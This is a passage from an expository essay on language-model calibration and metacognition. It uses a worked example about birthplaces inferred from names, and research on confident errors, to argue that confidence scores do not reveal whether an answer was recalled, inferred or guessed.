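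In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the task was to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral 7B had the highest d′ of the four models (1.60) but the lowest ratio (0.85). Gemma 2 had the lowest d′ (0.95) and a ratio of 1.05. The models' order by AUROC was the reverse of their order by this ratio. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Gemma was right 77% of the time and Mistral 71%.

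These ratios are hard to interpret. In experiments with people, the choice and the confidence rating are separate responses. Here, both d′ and meta-d′ come from the same token probabilities, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that information was missing from a separate report. A low ratio may partly reflect the shape of the data, because the calculation assumes that confidence varies equally for right and wrong answers, and Mistral's results departed strongly from this assumption.

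All these measures use some combination of the model's probabilities, its stated confidence and the correctness of its answers. None of the formulas includes how an answer was produced, so replacing a recalled answer with an inferred one that has the same probabilities, confidence and correctness leaves every score unchanged.

### Two sets of answers with the same calibration

Suppose two models name the country of birth of the same 100 people. Each model marks every answer 80%, and each gets 80 answers right. Their ECE is 0 and their AUROC is 0.5. But one model recalls each country, while the other infers it from the person's name. If 80 of the people were born where their names suggest and 20 were not, the results might look like this:

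| Process | Right when the name fits (80 people) | Right when it doesn't fit (20 people) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Inferred from the name | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The name-based model's errors cluster. If a reader asks about ten people with Swedish names who were all born in Minnesota, the name-based model gets all ten wrong, while the recalling model gets about two wrong on average. If the recalling model's errors are independent, it has only about a 0.6% chance of getting more than half wrong. Recalled errors can also cluster, for instance if a model learned many birthplaces from one unreliable book, but knowing whose names are misleading wouldn't help a reader find them.

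A reader who sees only "80%" also can't tell which new evidence should change their confidence in the answer. If a woman turns out to have taken her husband's surname, the answer one model inferred from her name loses most of its support, but the answer the other model recalled is unaffected. If a biographical dictionary in the training data turns out to have confused people's birthplaces with their homes, only the recalled answer becomes less credible.

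How the model produced its answer also determines how much its agreement should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose the reader has already guessed Sweden from the name, and the model also answers Sweden. If the model recalled its answer, the match is new evidence. In the table, a name-based guess and a recalled answer would both be right for 64 people and both wrong for 4, so when they match, they are right at least 94% of the time. If the model also guessed from the name, the match is not new evidence, and the chance of being right stays at 80%.

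Finally, the models differ on atypical cases. The name-based model is always right about people whose names fit, so it is more accurate than the recalling model for them. But in a group where half the names don't fit, the name-based model's accuracy would fall to 50% while the recalling model's stayed at 80%, and both would still give every answer 80% confidence.

Researchers could discover this by calculating calibration separately for people whose names fit and those whose names don't, but they would think to do so only if they suspected that the model relies on names. A label such as "inferred from the name" would give them a reason to check.

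### False answers with high confidence

False answers tend to have lower confidence than true ones, so some systems withhold answers below a threshold. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested how often a false answer has high confidence even when the model knows the right one. They collected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and examined the answers that became wrong.

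The researchers set the confidence threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, 10% to 40% of the false answers scored above it, depending on the model, questions and confidence measure. The problem was worse in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. About 20% of false answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the fine-tuned version.

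These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the base Mistral model's confident errors on trivia questions under two introductions. Of all the questions with a confident error under either introduction, 28% had one under both, while randomly chosen sets of the model's false answers overlapped by 5%. The models tested had up to 27 billion weights, and the 27-billion version of Gemma did no better than the 9-billion one.

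The correct source label for such an answer is unclear. The model had evidently stored the right fact but gave a different answer, and the researchers didn't trace where that answer came from. It might have come from a competing association or been a guess, and the model could have been highly confident in either case.

Training doesn't easily remove confident errors. Yax and colleagues trained their models to predict their own accuracy, which raised the average correlation with actual accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. But on subjects unlike the training questions, the predictions followed the models' consistency more closely than their accuracy. The researchers defined consistency as

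1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 94% and the others 2% each, its consistency is about 0.79. This is true whether the favoured option is right, which makes its accuracy 94%, or wrong, which makes it 2%.

When one model was trained on medical questions and tested on questions from different specialities, its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic questions close to its training examples, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model had learned how well it does on familiar kinds of question, as an observer could. Elsewhere, it had to rely on how strongly it favoured one answer, and a model can favour a wrong answer as strongly as a right one. They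 tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so larger models may do better.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used a test of the model's internal computation to sort false answers into two kinds. They asked two models with 7 or 8 billion weights about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each false answer, they blocked the part of the computation that carries information about the person to the point where the model answers. They called the answer "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise.

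In their example of an association, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because he has strong links with the city. By contrast, a model that names Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person may have no relevant information about her.

The researchers then tested how well various signals separated each kind of false answer from correct ones. The AUROC values for Llama 3 8B were as follows:

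| Signal | Associated false answers | Unassociated false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Consistency across five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the model's last activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Token probability did not help find associated errors, and even the probe did poorly. The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to one kind of false answer. It then refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind, but only 33% of the associated kind. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the best-known group of people and 1% of those about the least-known.

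This is discouraging for detecting falsehoods but somewhat encouraging for source labels. The signals seem to reflect whether an answer draws on stored information about the person, which is close to the difference between "recalled" and "guessed". Part of the difference between the two groups is built into the test, because Cheang and colleagues defined them by how much the model relied on information about the person. But associated errors also resembled correct answers under interventions that weren't used to define the groups.

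Even so, a model can produce an answer from an association without recalling the answer itself. The model in the Obama example has stored a link between him and Chicago, but it may never have stored a claim that he was born there. In that case, neither "recalled" nor "guessed" would be accurate, because the model used a stored link but didn't retrieve a stored claim.

### When the source affects the confidence

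The example with 100 names assumes that recalled and inferred answers have equally good confidence ratings. Real models may be better calibrated for some sources than for others. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compared models limited in different ways, for instance by reducing their size, damaging part of their memory or cutting their reasoning short. It also tested answers based on supplied evidence.

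Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in how overconfident they were. Partial or outdated memory led to much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence. If this holds generally, an answer the model recalled and marked 90% confident would often be less likely to be correct than one it derived from a document and marked the same. An accurate source label could then help a user correct the percentage.

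Memorised solutions might also make a model overestimate what it can do. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that the models claimed they could solve. The researchers then changed the terminology, translated the instructions and altered the numbers by about 15%, while trying to keep the difficulty the same. They asked each model to answer the new versions or mark them as infeasible.

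GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 marked 79% of the altered problems as infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' original confidence came from memorised problems and solutions, which the models had mistaken for an ability to reason.

However, the researchers didn't check whether the original problems or solutions were in the training data. Another model made some of the changes, and the researchers inspected only 10% of the results, so some altered problems may have been harder or no longer made sense. The models may also have been more willing to accept problems they had just written. The findings show the models' judgements were unstable, but give only indirect evidence that memorisation was the cause. All four models date from early 2025 or before.

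A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models were less overconfident when their own answer was presented to them as the user's, which improved calibration by up to 26%. Confidence therefore partly reflects something that doesn't indicate whether the model recalled or inferred the answer.

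### Is a source label only a rough confidence rating?

A sceptic could argue that "recalled", "inferred" and "guessed" are just words for high, medium and low confidence. The single-process account of remember/know judgements is a similar claim about people. The idea is plausible for models because, in ordinary text, "I remember" often appears with certainty and "I'm guessing" with doubt. Even PRISM defines guesswork partly by a lack of consistency.

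To test this view, an experimenter would vary the process and the confidence separately:

| What changes | If labels only express confidence | If labels track the process |
|---|---|---|
| The process, with equal confidence | The label stays the same | The label changes |
| The confidence, with the same process | The label changes | The label stays the same |

In the Ada Merrin case, an experimenter would first compare recalled and inferred answers of "Peru" that have the same confidence. They would then make the model more or less confident in a recalled answer, perhaps by training it on the fact once or many times. If labels followed confidence in both tests, across many facts and several measures of confidence, that would strongly support the sceptic's view. Several measures are needed because a label could reflect token probability but not stated confidence, or the reverse.

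No study seems to have run both tests with these three labels. In the delayed word-pair test, Llama 3.3 70B labelled sources most accurately when its confidence was least informative about its mistakes, so a model can do better at one task while doing worse at the other. But the labels in that test only identified who had supplied a word.

The sceptic also has to say which kind of confidence the labels express. Moran and Whiting (2026) analysed 20 frontier models in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, and they question whether models' confidence judgements reflect their own abilities at all. A model could instead base both its confidence percentage and its source label on how hard a question looks.

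Even if the sceptic is right about the labels that models now produce, how a model produces a claim is different from how confident it is in that claim. The two models in the example have identical confidence, but only one of them fails whenever a name is misleading. Labels that only repeat the confidence rating would leave out this difference.

### When a percentage is enough

A user doesn't always need to know the process. If they must decide now, can't check the answer and care only about whether it is right, a well-calibrated probability is sufficient. They should act on the answer if

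p × gain > (1 − p) × loss,

where p is the probability that it is right. In a quiz that awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 3 for a wrong one, an answer with a probability of 80% gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. This is true whether the model recalled it or inferred it from a name.

However, the percentage must apply to the case at hand. A player who can see that a question is about an emigrant should no longer rely on the overall 80% for a name-based answer. How the answer was produced also matters if the user wants to check it, combine it with other evidence, or base a decision on many answers that could all be wrong for the same reason.

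Some models don't provide a useful signal of confidence. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), 20 frontier models answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Across five groups of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was on average 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Five other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers, although almost all of them were right.

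The most accurate models weren't the best at withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones. In rankings that left out DeepSeek R1, GLM-5 came first for accuracy but ninth for the size of this difference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for the difference. Cacioli tested each model only once, so the exact ranks may change. Still, a user who relies on confidence alone should check that the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on the kind of question they want to ask.

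### What a correct source label leaves out

Source labels also leave something out, because a claim can be correctly labeled and still be false. The recalling model could correctly label all 100 answers "recalled" even though 20 of them are false. A recalled claim can be false because the training text was wrong, as with the novelist from Bergen, or because the fact has since changed, as when a model names a prime minister who has left office.

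"Inferred" also covers very different degrees of support. If someone was born in Tolvet and Tolvet is in Peru, then they were certainly born in Peru. Concluding from someone's surname that they are Swedish is much weaker, but both conclusions are labeled "inferred". A guess can also have a good chance of being right if there are few possible answers. People who guess the result of a coin toss are right half the time, and many people are right less often than that when they try to recall the birthplaces of minor novelists.
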